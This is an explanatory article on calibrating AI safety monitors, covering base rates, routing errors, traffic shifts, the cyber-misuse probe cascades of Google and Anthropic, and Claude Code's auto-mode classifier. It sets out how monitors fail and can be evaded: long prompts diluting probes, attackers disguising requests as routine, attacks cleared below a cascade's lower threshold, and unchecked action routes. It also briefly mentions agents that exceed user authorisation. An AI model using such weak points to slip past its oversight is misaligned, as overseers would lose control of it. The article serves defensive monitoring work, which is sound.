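# Keeping AI safety monitors calibrated across different kinds of cases

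## How a monitor that sorts cases by type can become miscalibrated

A safety monitor is a program that scores what an AI system reads or does for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. The cases it scores may be users' prompts, the system's replies, commands that an AI agent is about to run, or a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A score above a fixed threshold raises an alarm. Depending on the operator, an alarm blocks the reply, pauses the conversation or sends the case to a human reviewer.

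One kind of monitor, a probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. It takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Another kind, a guard model, is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It takes more compute because it must process the whole text itself. To save compute, an operator can chain monitors into a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute passes only some cases to one that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade built around Claude models in which a probe's output determines whether a second classifier examines an exchange. The final score averages the outputs of the two.

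Many monitors also sort cases by type. A case type, or group, is a subpopulation of cases, such as long prompts, shell commands or medical questions. Groups may overlap, since a long prompt can also be a medical question. A rule or model called the router assigns each case to a type, which determines the detector, score adjustment or threshold that applies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a router in a deployed product. A fast topical classifier checks conversations for content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Whatever it flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place responses in a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. OpenAI also sorts users. It applies stricter content rules to users "known or predicted to be under 18" and a more conservative refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

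In all these places, the monitor uses a predicted type instead of the true one. The type the router records, called the routing variable, can therefore be wrong, in which case the monitor applies a score adjustment or threshold meant for a different type of case.

### Error rates and base rates

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that raise none. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as misbehaviour monitors, calls these the false alarm rate and the miss rate. It says both matter because every miss is a potential risk, while frequent false alarms trigger needless interventions and overwhelm reviewers. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

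An operator who knows both rates still does not know how far to believe an alarm. That depends on the base rate as well, the share of harmful cases in the traffic. Writing b for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the precision, which is the share of alarms that are right:

precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

When harm is rare, false alarms from the many benign cases far outnumber true alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, gives an example. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the entries that GPT-5.1 flagged were faulty. A flag therefore only doubled the probability that an entry was faulty. The base rate did not affect how the tools ranked, because it does not affect their false positive rates or detection rates. A benchmark can thus identify the better tool and still badly mislead readers about how often its alarms will be right.

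*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models as predictive monitors of unethical behaviour. It assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the rate of malicious user queries because no better figure was available, and counts a monitor as informative if its FNR is at most 25% and its precision at least 70%. None of the models tested met both conditions. They are hard to meet together because, by the formula, a monitor that misses a quarter of the harmful cases must keep its FPR below about 2.8% to reach 70% precision.

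Sorting changes the base rate within a monitor, because a stage that receives only suspicious cases sees a different population from the incoming traffic. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will process. In seven of them, a later stage sees only the inputs that an earlier stage flagged or was uncertain about. None of the 19 reports what share of the inputs reaching a later stage are attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also ran their own gateway on 25,000 prompts, split evenly between attacks and benign inputs. A "benign" verdict from the neural classifier at the end of the chain could release only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. Replacing that classifier with a much stronger one hardly changed the results. An error count over all the traffic would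 not have revealed this selection effect.

### The probability a score stands for

Operators often read a score as a probability, which is justified if the score is calibrated. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran et al., 2024) defines calibration as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, where f(X) is the score of case X, and Y equals 1 if the event occurs. For example, the event should occur in 20% of all cases with a score of 0.2.

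Calibration is averaged over all cases that share a score, and those cases may have little else in common. Detommaso and colleagues imagine a language model that answers questions about the capitals of US states and gives citations for theorems in functional analysis. Its confidence score can be systematically too high for the citations and too low for the capitals, and still be perfectly calibrated over the two together.

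The same thing can happen to a safety monitor. Suppose 90% of the cases that a monitor gives a particular high score are routine requests, and 2% of those are harmful. The other 10% concern infrastructure such as power grids, and 20% of those are harmful. The overall rate of harm is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A monitor that assigns a 3.8% probability of harm to this score is calibrated for these cases as a whole, but its estimate is nearly twice the actual rate for routine requests and less than a fifth of the actual rate for infrastructure cases.

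Real classifiers make errors of this kind. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a neural network to predict cardiovascular disease on 70,000 patient records and then recalibrated its scores by a standard method. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between score and observed frequency, was only 0.74%. But the scores were underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. Kelly and Smyth also proved that a two-class classifier can have zero calibration error when measured across its own scores and an average error of 25 percentage points when measured across some other variable.

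*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models used as evaluators. Several look reasonably calibrated when all domains are pooled, but the pooling can hide substantial miscalibration in particular domains. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the guard models of that time were overconfident, with several giving most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. Even the two with the best averages had an expected calibration error above 10%. Each model's error also varied widely between datasets, so its average would be a poor guide to its error on any one of them.

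The natural response is to map the score to 2% for routine requests and 20% for requests about infrastructure. Multicalibration extends this to many types at once by requiring approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap.

### The alarm rate at a threshold

Engineers also use "calibrated" to mean that a threshold has been set to give a chosen alarm rate on a particular body of traffic. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are "calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1%" on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The developers chose each threshold so that the system refuses one in a thousand of these conversations. That rate doesn't show what share of the refused conversations is harmful.

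A monitor's probabilities and its alarm rate can go wrong independently. If an engineer halves every score and the threshold, the same cases raise alarms as before, so the false positive and false negative rates don't change. But a case with an 80% chance of being harmful now has a score of 0.4, so anyone who reads the score as a probability will underestimate the risk.

Conversely, a monitor's probabilities can be correct for every type of case while its false positive rate (FPR) differs widely between types. Suppose the monitor in the example knows each case's true type and correctly attaches a probability of 2% to routine requests with the high score and 20% to infrastructure requests with the same score. Only this score raises an alarm, and 10,000 cases receive it. If the traffic as a whole contains 980,000 benign routine requests and 10,000 benign infrastructure requests, alarms go off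 for 8,820 of the routine ones, an FPR of 0.9%, and 800 of the infrastructure ones, an FPR of 8%. The overall FPR is 0.97%. An operator who aimed for 1% and checked only the total would miss that benign infrastructure requests, such as engineers' legitimate questions about power grids, set off alarms about nine times as often as benign routine requests.

Separate thresholds could bring the two FPRs together, but this involves a trade-off. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that if base rates differ between groups and the outcome is not perfectly predictable, no procedure can have the same FPR and FNR in every group while its positive and negative predictions are also equally accurate in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows a related conflict: calibrated scores cannot have the same average in two groups whose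 base rates differ. An operator therefore has to decide whether to equalize the chance that an alarm is correct or the FPR across types.

Changes in traffic can also affect a monitor's error rates and its calibration differently. *Shift Happens* (2021) follows a common classification of such changes. In a prior probability shift, harmful cases become more or less common, but harmful and benign cases each look the same as before. The FPR and FNR stay the same, because each is a rate within one class, but the probability attached to a score becomes wrong until someone uses Bayes' theorem to correct it for the new base rate. In a covariate shift, different kinds of cases arrive, but any given case is as likely to be harmful as it was. A score that equals the true probability for each individual case stays calibrated, though the alarm rate may rise because more benign cases fall near the threshold.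 A score that is right only on average over unlike cases can become miscalibrated when the mix changes.

### When the router guesses the type

So far the monitor has known which cases concern infrastructure. A real router makes mistakes, and the following identity describes what they do to the score:

P(harm | score, assigned type k) = Σⱼ P(true type j | score, assigned type k) × P(harm | score, true type j)

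Among cases that receive a given score and that the router assigns to type k, the rate of harm is an average of the rates for the true types, weighted by each type's share of those cases.

Suppose the router labels 90% of each type correctly in the same 10,000 high-scoring cases. It labels 900 of the 1,000 infrastructure cases "infrastructure", but it also gives that label to 900 of the 9,000 routine cases. Half the cases labeled "infrastructure" are therefore routine, and the rate of harm among them all is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The cases labeled "routine" consist of 8,100 routine cases and 100 infrastructure cases, and their rate of harm is 2.2%. An operator who assumes a 20% rate of harm for the "infrastructure" label expects 360 harmful cases among the 1,800 but will find 198.

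When routine cases outnumber infrastructure cases nine to one, a router that is 90% accurate on each type fills half of the infrastructure slot with routine cases. This happens because the 10% of routine cases it misroutes are as numerous as the 90% of infrastructure cases it routes correctly. The routine slot is barely affected, since few infrastructure cases end up there.

The identity assumes that, once the score and the true type are known, the router's assignment carries no further information about harm. Only then can its last factor, the rate of harm given the score and the true type, leave out the router's assignment. Epidemiologists face the same issue when they misclassify who was exposed to a substance, and they call the misclassification non-differential when the errors are unrelated to the outcome. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome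 misclassifications* (2019) defines the condition as the recorded exposure being independent of the outcome, given the true exposure and the other measured variables. The identity needs the same condition, with type in place of exposure, harm in place of outcome, and the score in place of the other variables. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* adds that errors of this kind tend, with some exceptions, to make groups look more alike than they are. Here, the true gap between the types is 18 percentage points, while the gap between the router's labels is about 9.

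The assumption is doubtful for a safety monitor, because some of the people who write its inputs want to mislead it. Somebody planning to attack a power grid may well phrase the request as routine maintenance. Suppose the router still recognises 900 of the 1,000 infrastructure cases, but 80 of the 100 it misses are harmful. Then the rate of harm under "infrastructure" falls to 7.7% and the rate under "routine" rises to 3.0%, even though the router's accuracy for each type is still 90%.

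Sorting errors that are tied to the outcome can also exaggerate a difference between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a lending example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and all of them get loans. The low-income neighbourhood has the reverse, and nobody there gets a loan. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood will measure 100% and 0%. If the same number of errors had been unrelated to the loan decision, the measured rates would have been 58% and 42%, a gap of only 16 points. The same guessing accuracy can therefore shrink a gap or more than double it, and an operator has to know why the router errs to tell which will happen.

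One repair avoids the assumption. The operator collects cases as the router labelled them, finds out which were harmful, and replaces each score with the observed frequency of harm among cases with that score and label, which is 11% for "infrastructure" and 2.2% for "routine". *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives a general form of this method, which divides the cases into regions and replaces each score with the expected outcome given the score and the region. The resulting classifier is calibrated. When the regions are the router's labels, the operator measures the left-hand side of the identity directly and does not need to know the true types.

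The repaired score is still right only on average. Given their true types, half the cases under "infrastructure" have a 20% chance of being harmful and half have a 2% chance, so 11% is wrong for every one of them. The method also needs labelled cases for every slot, and these run out quickly. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* that each subgroup shrinks as more variables define it, and that methods with statistical guarantees for finding or correcting badly calibrated subgroups typically need tens or even hundreds of thousands of observations. The shortage is worse when harm is rare, since 1,000 labelled cases from the "routine" slot would contain only about 22 harmful ones.

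### When the mix of types changes

Traffic after deployment seldom matches the data engineers used to tune a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that robustness to such shifts remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers. In the simplest kind of shift, only the share of traffic belonging to each type changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this sub-population shift and writes it as a change from Σ αᵢpᵢ(x, y) to Σ βᵢpᵢ(x, y). The shares change from αᵢ to βᵢ, while each type's distribution of cases and outcomes, pᵢ, stays the same.

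Suppose infrastructure traffic grows ninefold relative to routine traffic, so that half the high-scoring cases are now infrastructure and half are routine. The router's accuracy is unchanged, and the rates of harm are still 20% for infrastructure cases and 2% for routine ones. Out of 5,000 cases of each type, the router sends 4,500 infrastructure cases and 500 routine cases to the infrastructure slot. The slot is now 90% infrastructure, and its rate of harm is 18.2%.

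| High-scoring cases | Share harmful, 90% routine | Share harmful, half routine |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "infrastructure" by the 90% router | 11% | 18.2% |
| Sent to "routine" by the 90% router | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| True infrastructure cases (perfect routing) | 20% | 20% |
| True routine cases (perfect routing) | 2% | 2% |
| All cases pooled | 3.8% | 11% |

The recalibration no longer holds, because the monitor still assigns probabilities of 11% and 2.2% to cases whose true rates are now 18.2% and 3.8%. If the operator sends a case to a human reviewer when the probability of harm exceeds 15%, the cases labeled "infrastructure" should now go to review, but none of them will. As the weights in the identity show, the share of true infrastructure cases in a slot depends both on how often the router errs and on how many cases of each type it receives. Recalibrating on the router's labels therefore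 builds the old mix of cases into the new score.

With perfect routing, each slot holds a single type, so every weight is one or zero and a change in the mix cannot move either rate. Without any sorting, the monitor's pooled rate nearly triples when the mix changes, from 3.8% to 11%. With the imperfect router, each of the two rates rises by a factor of about 1.7. Sorting by a guessed type therefore gives partial protection against a changing mix, and a better router gives more.

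An operator who knows the new mix and the router's error rates can put the new weights into the identity and recompute both figures without labelling any new cases. This works because the change has not affected the last factor.

### When harm changes within a type

The last factor can change too. Suppose somebody publishes a flaw in widely used control software. Once-harmless questions about that software can now help an intruder. The requests look the same and get the same scores, but the share of high-scoring infrastructure cases that are harmful rises from 20% to 30%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* calls this concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but the relation between input and outcome changes.

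Even perfect routing doesn't help here, because the 20% rate is now wrong for infrastructure cases. Re-estimating the mix doesn't help either, because reweighting can only produce values between the old rates of 2% and 20%, and the infrastructure rate now lies outside that range. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental comparison of methods that estimate how common a class is in unlabelled data, describes concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any such method and reports no known method designed to counter it.

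With an imperfect router, the change within the infrastructure type is also easy to mistake for a change in the mix of cases. In the original traffic, with nine routine cases to one infrastructure case, the change would raise the rate of harm under the "infrastructure" label from 11% to 16%. The operator would see the same 16% if the rates within both types stayed the same but the infrastructure share of high-scoring cases rose from 10% to 28%. If the router's accuracy has held steady, the operator can tell the two apart without any labels by checking what share of high-scoring cases the router sends to "infrastructure". The shift in mix would raise that share from 18% to about 32%, whereas a change within the type would leave it at 18%. If the share has not moved but the rate of harm has, the operator needs freshly labelled infrastructure cases to find the new rate for that type.

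## Google's cyber-misuse probes: one threshold for nine kinds of traffic

An operator can also do without a router and apply one threshold to every case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, tests this approach with probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025. Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs on public Gemini services. The researchers measured errors separately on nine kinds of traffic, so their results show how much the error rates of one threshold can vary between them.

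### How the researchers chose the threshold

The probes read Gemini's activations at a layer halfway through the model. Each token, a word or a piece of one, has its own activations, and a probe combines them all into one score for the prompt.

Four of the nine test sets are benign. Two of these contain ordinary traffic: one has short coding prompts, and the other has long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by attaching whole code repositories to coding requests. The other two benign sets, one of short prompts and one of multi-turn conversations, contain legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. The remaining five sets contain attacks: one set each of short, long and multi-turn attacks, and two sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards.

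For each probe, the researchers picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on security questions at 2. These weights reflect a preference for almost no alarms on ordinary prompts, while accepting occasional alarms on security questions.

However, the validation data contained only two of the nine kinds of traffic, short ordinary prompts and short attacks. In practice, the threshold therefore minimised

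50 × FPR(short ordinary prompts) + 5 × FNR(short attacks),

and the weight of 2 played no part in choosing it. Even the short ordinary prompts differed between the two stages, since the validation prompts had nothing to do with coding and the test prompts were all about coding. The researchers arranged this deliberately, so that the test would show how each threshold coped with unfamiliar traffic.

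### What long prompts do to a score

The table gives the error rates of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs. Flash returns a verdict directly, so it needs no threshold.

| Error rate (%) | Plain attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts | Rolling-window probe | MultiMax probe, 20 heads | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
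| False alarms: short ordinary prompts | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: long ordinary prompts | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: short security questions | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| False alarms: security conversations | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 19.7 |
| Misses: short attacks | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Misses: long attacks | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
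| Misses: multi-turn attacks | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 13.5 |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Misses: newly generated jailbreaks | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted test error | 3.53 | 2.38 | 2.64 | 38.14 | 2.04 |

The plain attention probe misses 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It scores each token and takes a weighted average, with weights learned in training. The weights add up to one over the whole prompt, so nearly a million tokens of code can outweigh a harmful request of a hundred tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe the same fault in a simpler probe that weights all tokens equally. The harmful part of a long input can be too small to stand out from the noise. They instead take a moving average of the token scores and use its highest value. When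 the Google researchers tried this on a simple linear probe, misses on long attacks fell from 99% to 1.7%, but false alarms rose from 0.5% to 13.6% on long ordinary prompts and from 8% to 75% on security conversations.

Taking the highest token score makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose each token of a benign prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000, or about 59%, chance. The MultiMax probe has several "heads", each of which scores every token for a different learned feature, and it adds up the highest score from each head. With 20 heads, it caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the 812 benign long prompts. It flagged only 1.1% of short ordinary prompts, so a test on short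 prompts would have shown little of the problem.

The researchers found two ways to handle long prompts. One was to train the attention probe on them, which reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%. This took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts, because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The other was to change how the probe combines tokens, using a rolling-window probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts. The researchers chose it for further experiments.

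Solving the length problem left large differences in error rates between other types of traffic. The selected probe still misses 26% of multi-turn attacks and flags 11.5% of benign security conversations. The 11.5% figure is imprecise. Every published rate for those conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which implies that the test set contains 61 of them, so one extra false alarm would add 1.6 percentage points.

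### The test error as an average under a chosen mix

The last row of the table condenses nine error rates into one. The published values fit the formula

test error = (50 × A + 5 × B + 2 × C) / 57,

where A is the average false positive rate on the two ordinary sets, B the average miss rate on the five attack sets, and C the average false positive rate on the two sets of security questions. For the plain attention probe this gives (50 × 0.15 + 5 × 35.9 + 2 × 6.7) / 57 = 3.5%. Its 88% miss rate on long attacks accounts for only 1.5 points of that.

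The formula also sets the mix of traffic. Long prompts make up half of A and a fifth of B, but prompts of nearly a million tokens are probably far rarer in most services. The next table shows how the ranking depends on the mix and the weights. In the second column, the weights stay at 50, 5 and 2, but long prompts make up only 1% of both ordinary traffic and attacks, and the other four attack sets share the rest of the attacks equally. The third column uses the published mix and the same thresholds, but lowers the weight of missed attacks from 5 to 1. The fourth gives the researchers' own results for that lower weight, for which they chose the thresholds again.

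| Weighted test error (%) | As published | Long prompts at 1% | Misses weighted 1, same thresholds | Misses weighted 1, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention probe | 3.53 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Rolling-window probe | 2.64 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 38.14 | 3.6 | 39.9 | 11.96 |

When long prompts are rare, the plain attention probe does slightly better than the selected one, and the MultiMax probe's error falls by a factor of ten, even though the probes themselves are unchanged. If the thresholds stay the same, the plain attention probe also does better than the selected one when the weight of missed attacks is below about 2.4.

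With new thresholds, the selected probe regains a narrow lead. But the plain attention probe still ranks third of the fifteen classifiers compared, even though it misses 92% of long attacks. The researchers used a weight of 1 in an earlier version of the work. They raised it to 5 because the lower weight seemed to produce very high miss rates.

Operators can use an average weighted by actual use to estimate how many false alarms benign traffic will cause. The average is less reliable for missed attacks, because attackers choose what to send. If they discover that long prompts get through, long prompts will rise above 1% of attacks, and the plain attention probe's overall miss rate will climb towards 88%. The miss rate on the worst type therefore matters even if that type has been rare.

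### Separate thresholds for known types

Length is an unusually convenient case type because a system can count tokens exactly and so route prompts by length without sorting errors. The plain attention probe raises no false alarms on long ordinary prompts but misses most long attacks, so its threshold may be too high for long inputs. The MultiMax probe has the opposite pattern, so its threshold may be too low. A separate threshold for long prompts would help if long attacks still tend to score higher than long benign prompts. The published error rates don't show whether they do, because each was measured at a single threshold.

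Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did use separate thresholds. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, while Beam works as an agent over long sessions. Benign scores are distributed differently in users' requests and in Beam's own work, and the system can tell the two apart, so each has its own threshold. The researchers chose the two thresholds together so that at most 5% of benign validation sessions would raise an alarm. On benign test sessions from the same sources, the rate was 5.44%.

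The researchers then ran the probe on other traffic without changing the thresholds. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions and 5.73% of 750 benign security requests. The second rate is about ten times the first, even though each security request is a single prompt and a coding session offers many chances for a false alarm. Sorting passages by who wrote them did not reduce the differences between subjects.

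Alfano and colleagues also found that detection weakened as more text preceded the passage in question, for both probes and three language models used as classifiers. They caution that the content of the passages changed along with the length, so length may not be the only cause.

### A cascade that routes by score

The Google researchers also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade that sorts cases by how confident the probe seems to be. The probe scores every prompt. The system treats a prompt that scores below a lower threshold as benign and raises an alarm for one that scores above an upper threshold. It sends anything in between to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict is final.

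To find the best pair of thresholds, the researchers start from a policy that sends every case to the language model and sort the cases by probe score. They calculate how the weighted error would change if the probe took over the lowest-scoring cases and labeled them benign, then do the same for the highest-scoring cases, which the probe would label harmful. The two changes don't affect each other, so they can be added together. The researchers then move cases to the probe from whichever end adds less error per language-model call saved, which gives the lowest error for each number of language-model calls. Some of these steps reduce the error because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

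The cascade deferred about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted test error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The 8% figure comes from the study's main text, but an appendix gives about 3%. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash also did better than Flash.

These comparisons are uncertain. The 95% intervals of most cascades overlap, and the researchers advise caution about their order. For a probe, the interval reflects how much the result would vary if they trained another hundred copies from different random starting points and again kept the best. For the language model, it reflects the limited size of the test sets. To combine the two, the researchers approximate the cascade's error as

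(1 − f) × probe error + f × language-model error,

where f is the share of cases deferred. For f = 8%, this gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The approximation treats the deferred cases as a random sample, but a cascade can beat both of its parts only because they are not. The intervals are therefore rough, and they don't cover the possibility that deployed traffic has a different mix from the test sets.

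### New traffic outside the uncertain band

The language model can correct the probe only on cases it receives. For attacks of a given type, the cascade's miss rate is

FNR = a + d × m,

where a is the share that scores below the lower threshold, d is the share in the uncertain band, and m is the language model's miss rate on the attacks it receives. Even a perfect language model cannot reduce the miss rate below a.

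Suppose a cascade defers 8% of its traffic to the language model, and then a new type of traffic arrives and makes up 5% of the total. If all the new cases fall in the uncertain band, the deferral rate rises to 0.95 × 8% + 5% = 12.6%. The operator pays for over 50% more language-model calls, but the language model judges every new case, as the cascade intends. If all the new cases fall outside the band, the deferral rate drops to 7.6% and the probe alone decides every new case. If 88% of the new attacks score below the lower threshold, the cascade misses at least 88% of them, however good the language model is. This second change is more dangerous, but the operator may see only a small saving. To detect it, an operator could also send a random sample of low-scoring cases to the language model.

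The selected probe handles long prompts well, so Google's cascade probably avoids this failure. But the researchers report the cascade's error as a weighted average over the nine test sets, which could hide a similar failure on another type of traffic.

Anthropic's cascades have only a lower threshold. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage clears low-scoring prompts and passes on all others, at a cost of

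cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is now the share of harmless traffic passed on. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If a new kind of benign traffic gets high probe scores, this design sends it to a second classifier that can outvote the probe. Google's design raises an alarm at once. At the lower end, the two have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who can make the weak first model certain that a prompt is safe will never face the stronger one.

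Research on cascades in general has long recognised this problem. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists a shift between training and test data as one situation where deferring by confidence can fail. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) says the reliability of such routing under a shift "remains largely unexplored".

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) criticises deferral by uncertainty even without a shift, because a probe's output can be uncertain on a case where the model it defers to would do no better. The paper proposes adding a second small probe that predicts how much deferring would improve the result. On four safety datasets, this method did better than deferral by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. However, the second probe uses the same internal representations as the safety probe, so its predictions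 may also be wrong for types of traffic missing from its training data.

### When scores lose their ordering

A cascade also relies on the language model to judge the difficult cases, and language models can be less accurate on long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 55% of long attacks and 11% of short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of long attacks and 9% of short ones.

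In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked seven Claude models from 2024 and 2025 to rate how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, from 1 to 5. The agent had to pay a user's debts. In the malicious transcripts it broke the rules, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting a forbidden transfer into smaller ones. The researchers lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens by inserting irrelevant email and file searches. They measured the "suspicion gap", the average score of malicious transcripts minus that of matching benign ones.

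In transcripts over 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes gave the benign versions higher scores than the malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between malicious and benign scores was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. The evidence is limited to 20 synthetic transcripts for each combination of transcript length and violation position, all from one banking task. Length doesn't fully explain the small gaps, because two of the four kinds of violation had them even in short transcripts.

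A separate threshold for long transcripts cannot repair scores like these. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit for any monitor that sees a single transcript:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of benign cases correctly passed. TV is the total variation distance, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far apart P₀ and P₁, the distributions of benign and harmful transcripts, are. The same bound holds for a threshold if P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of scores. If benign and harmful transcripts have identical score distributions, every threshold has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. A suspicion gap of zero is slightly weaker evidence that no threshold can separate them, since two distributions can have the same average and still differ.

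The information may still be in the transcript even when the score doesn't reflect it. Yang and colleagues used one model call to extract the relevant facts into a short "ledger" and a second to judge only the ledger. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation above 50,000 tokens, though the weakest model gained little on complex tasks. Xu found a similar effect in monitors that check whether a reply has leaked another customer's data. On leaks that a 20-line program always catches, telling nine language models what to check raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

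Both remedies depend on knowing what to look for. Yang and colleagues wrote a different extraction prompt for each of their four kinds of violation. A deployed monitor would have to run all four prompts on every transcript or guess which one applies, and guessing would reintroduce the router and its errors.

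## Claude Code's auto mode: fixed routing rules and a two-stage classifier

In Google's cascade, a probe's score determines which cases a language model judges. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses written rules to decide this instead. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most of these actions. In auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks them in the user's place.

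### Three routes for an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes three routes for actions. The first lets an action run without a check if it uses a built-in read-only tool, such as file search, or if the user has allowed it in a rule. The second does the same for edits to files inside the project directory, because the user can review them through version control. The third sends all other actions to a classifier. These include shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

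The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately. If an action is flagged, the same model rereads the same input, reasons step by step, and gives the final verdict. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a file can directly sway the verdict. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

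Claude Code routes each action by its tool, file path or matching user rule, all of which it can determine without relying on a model's guess. Anyone who knows the rules can predict an action's route. However, the route depends on the action's form, not its potential harm, and a harmful action on an unchecked route always passes. A better classifier cannot prevent these misses, as with the attacks that Google's probe clears on its own. The whole system's miss rate is u + (1 − u) × m, where u is the share of harmful actions that take an unchecked route and m is the classifier's miss rate on the rest.

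A user's own rules can increase u. Someone who tires of prompts in Manual mode may write a rule that allows every shell command, or every command that starts the Python interpreter, which can run any Python program. In auto mode, such a rule would send the riskiest commands down the unchecked route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were about as broad in practice.

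Claude Code sets broad rules aside when a session enters auto mode and restores them when the session leaves it. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, stay in force. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists two kinds of action that go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them: changes to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, and deletions of critical directories, such as the user's home directory. The list of broad rules is a best effort, and Anthropic says any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

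### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier on three datasets. The first has 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second has 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic collected these from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third has 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

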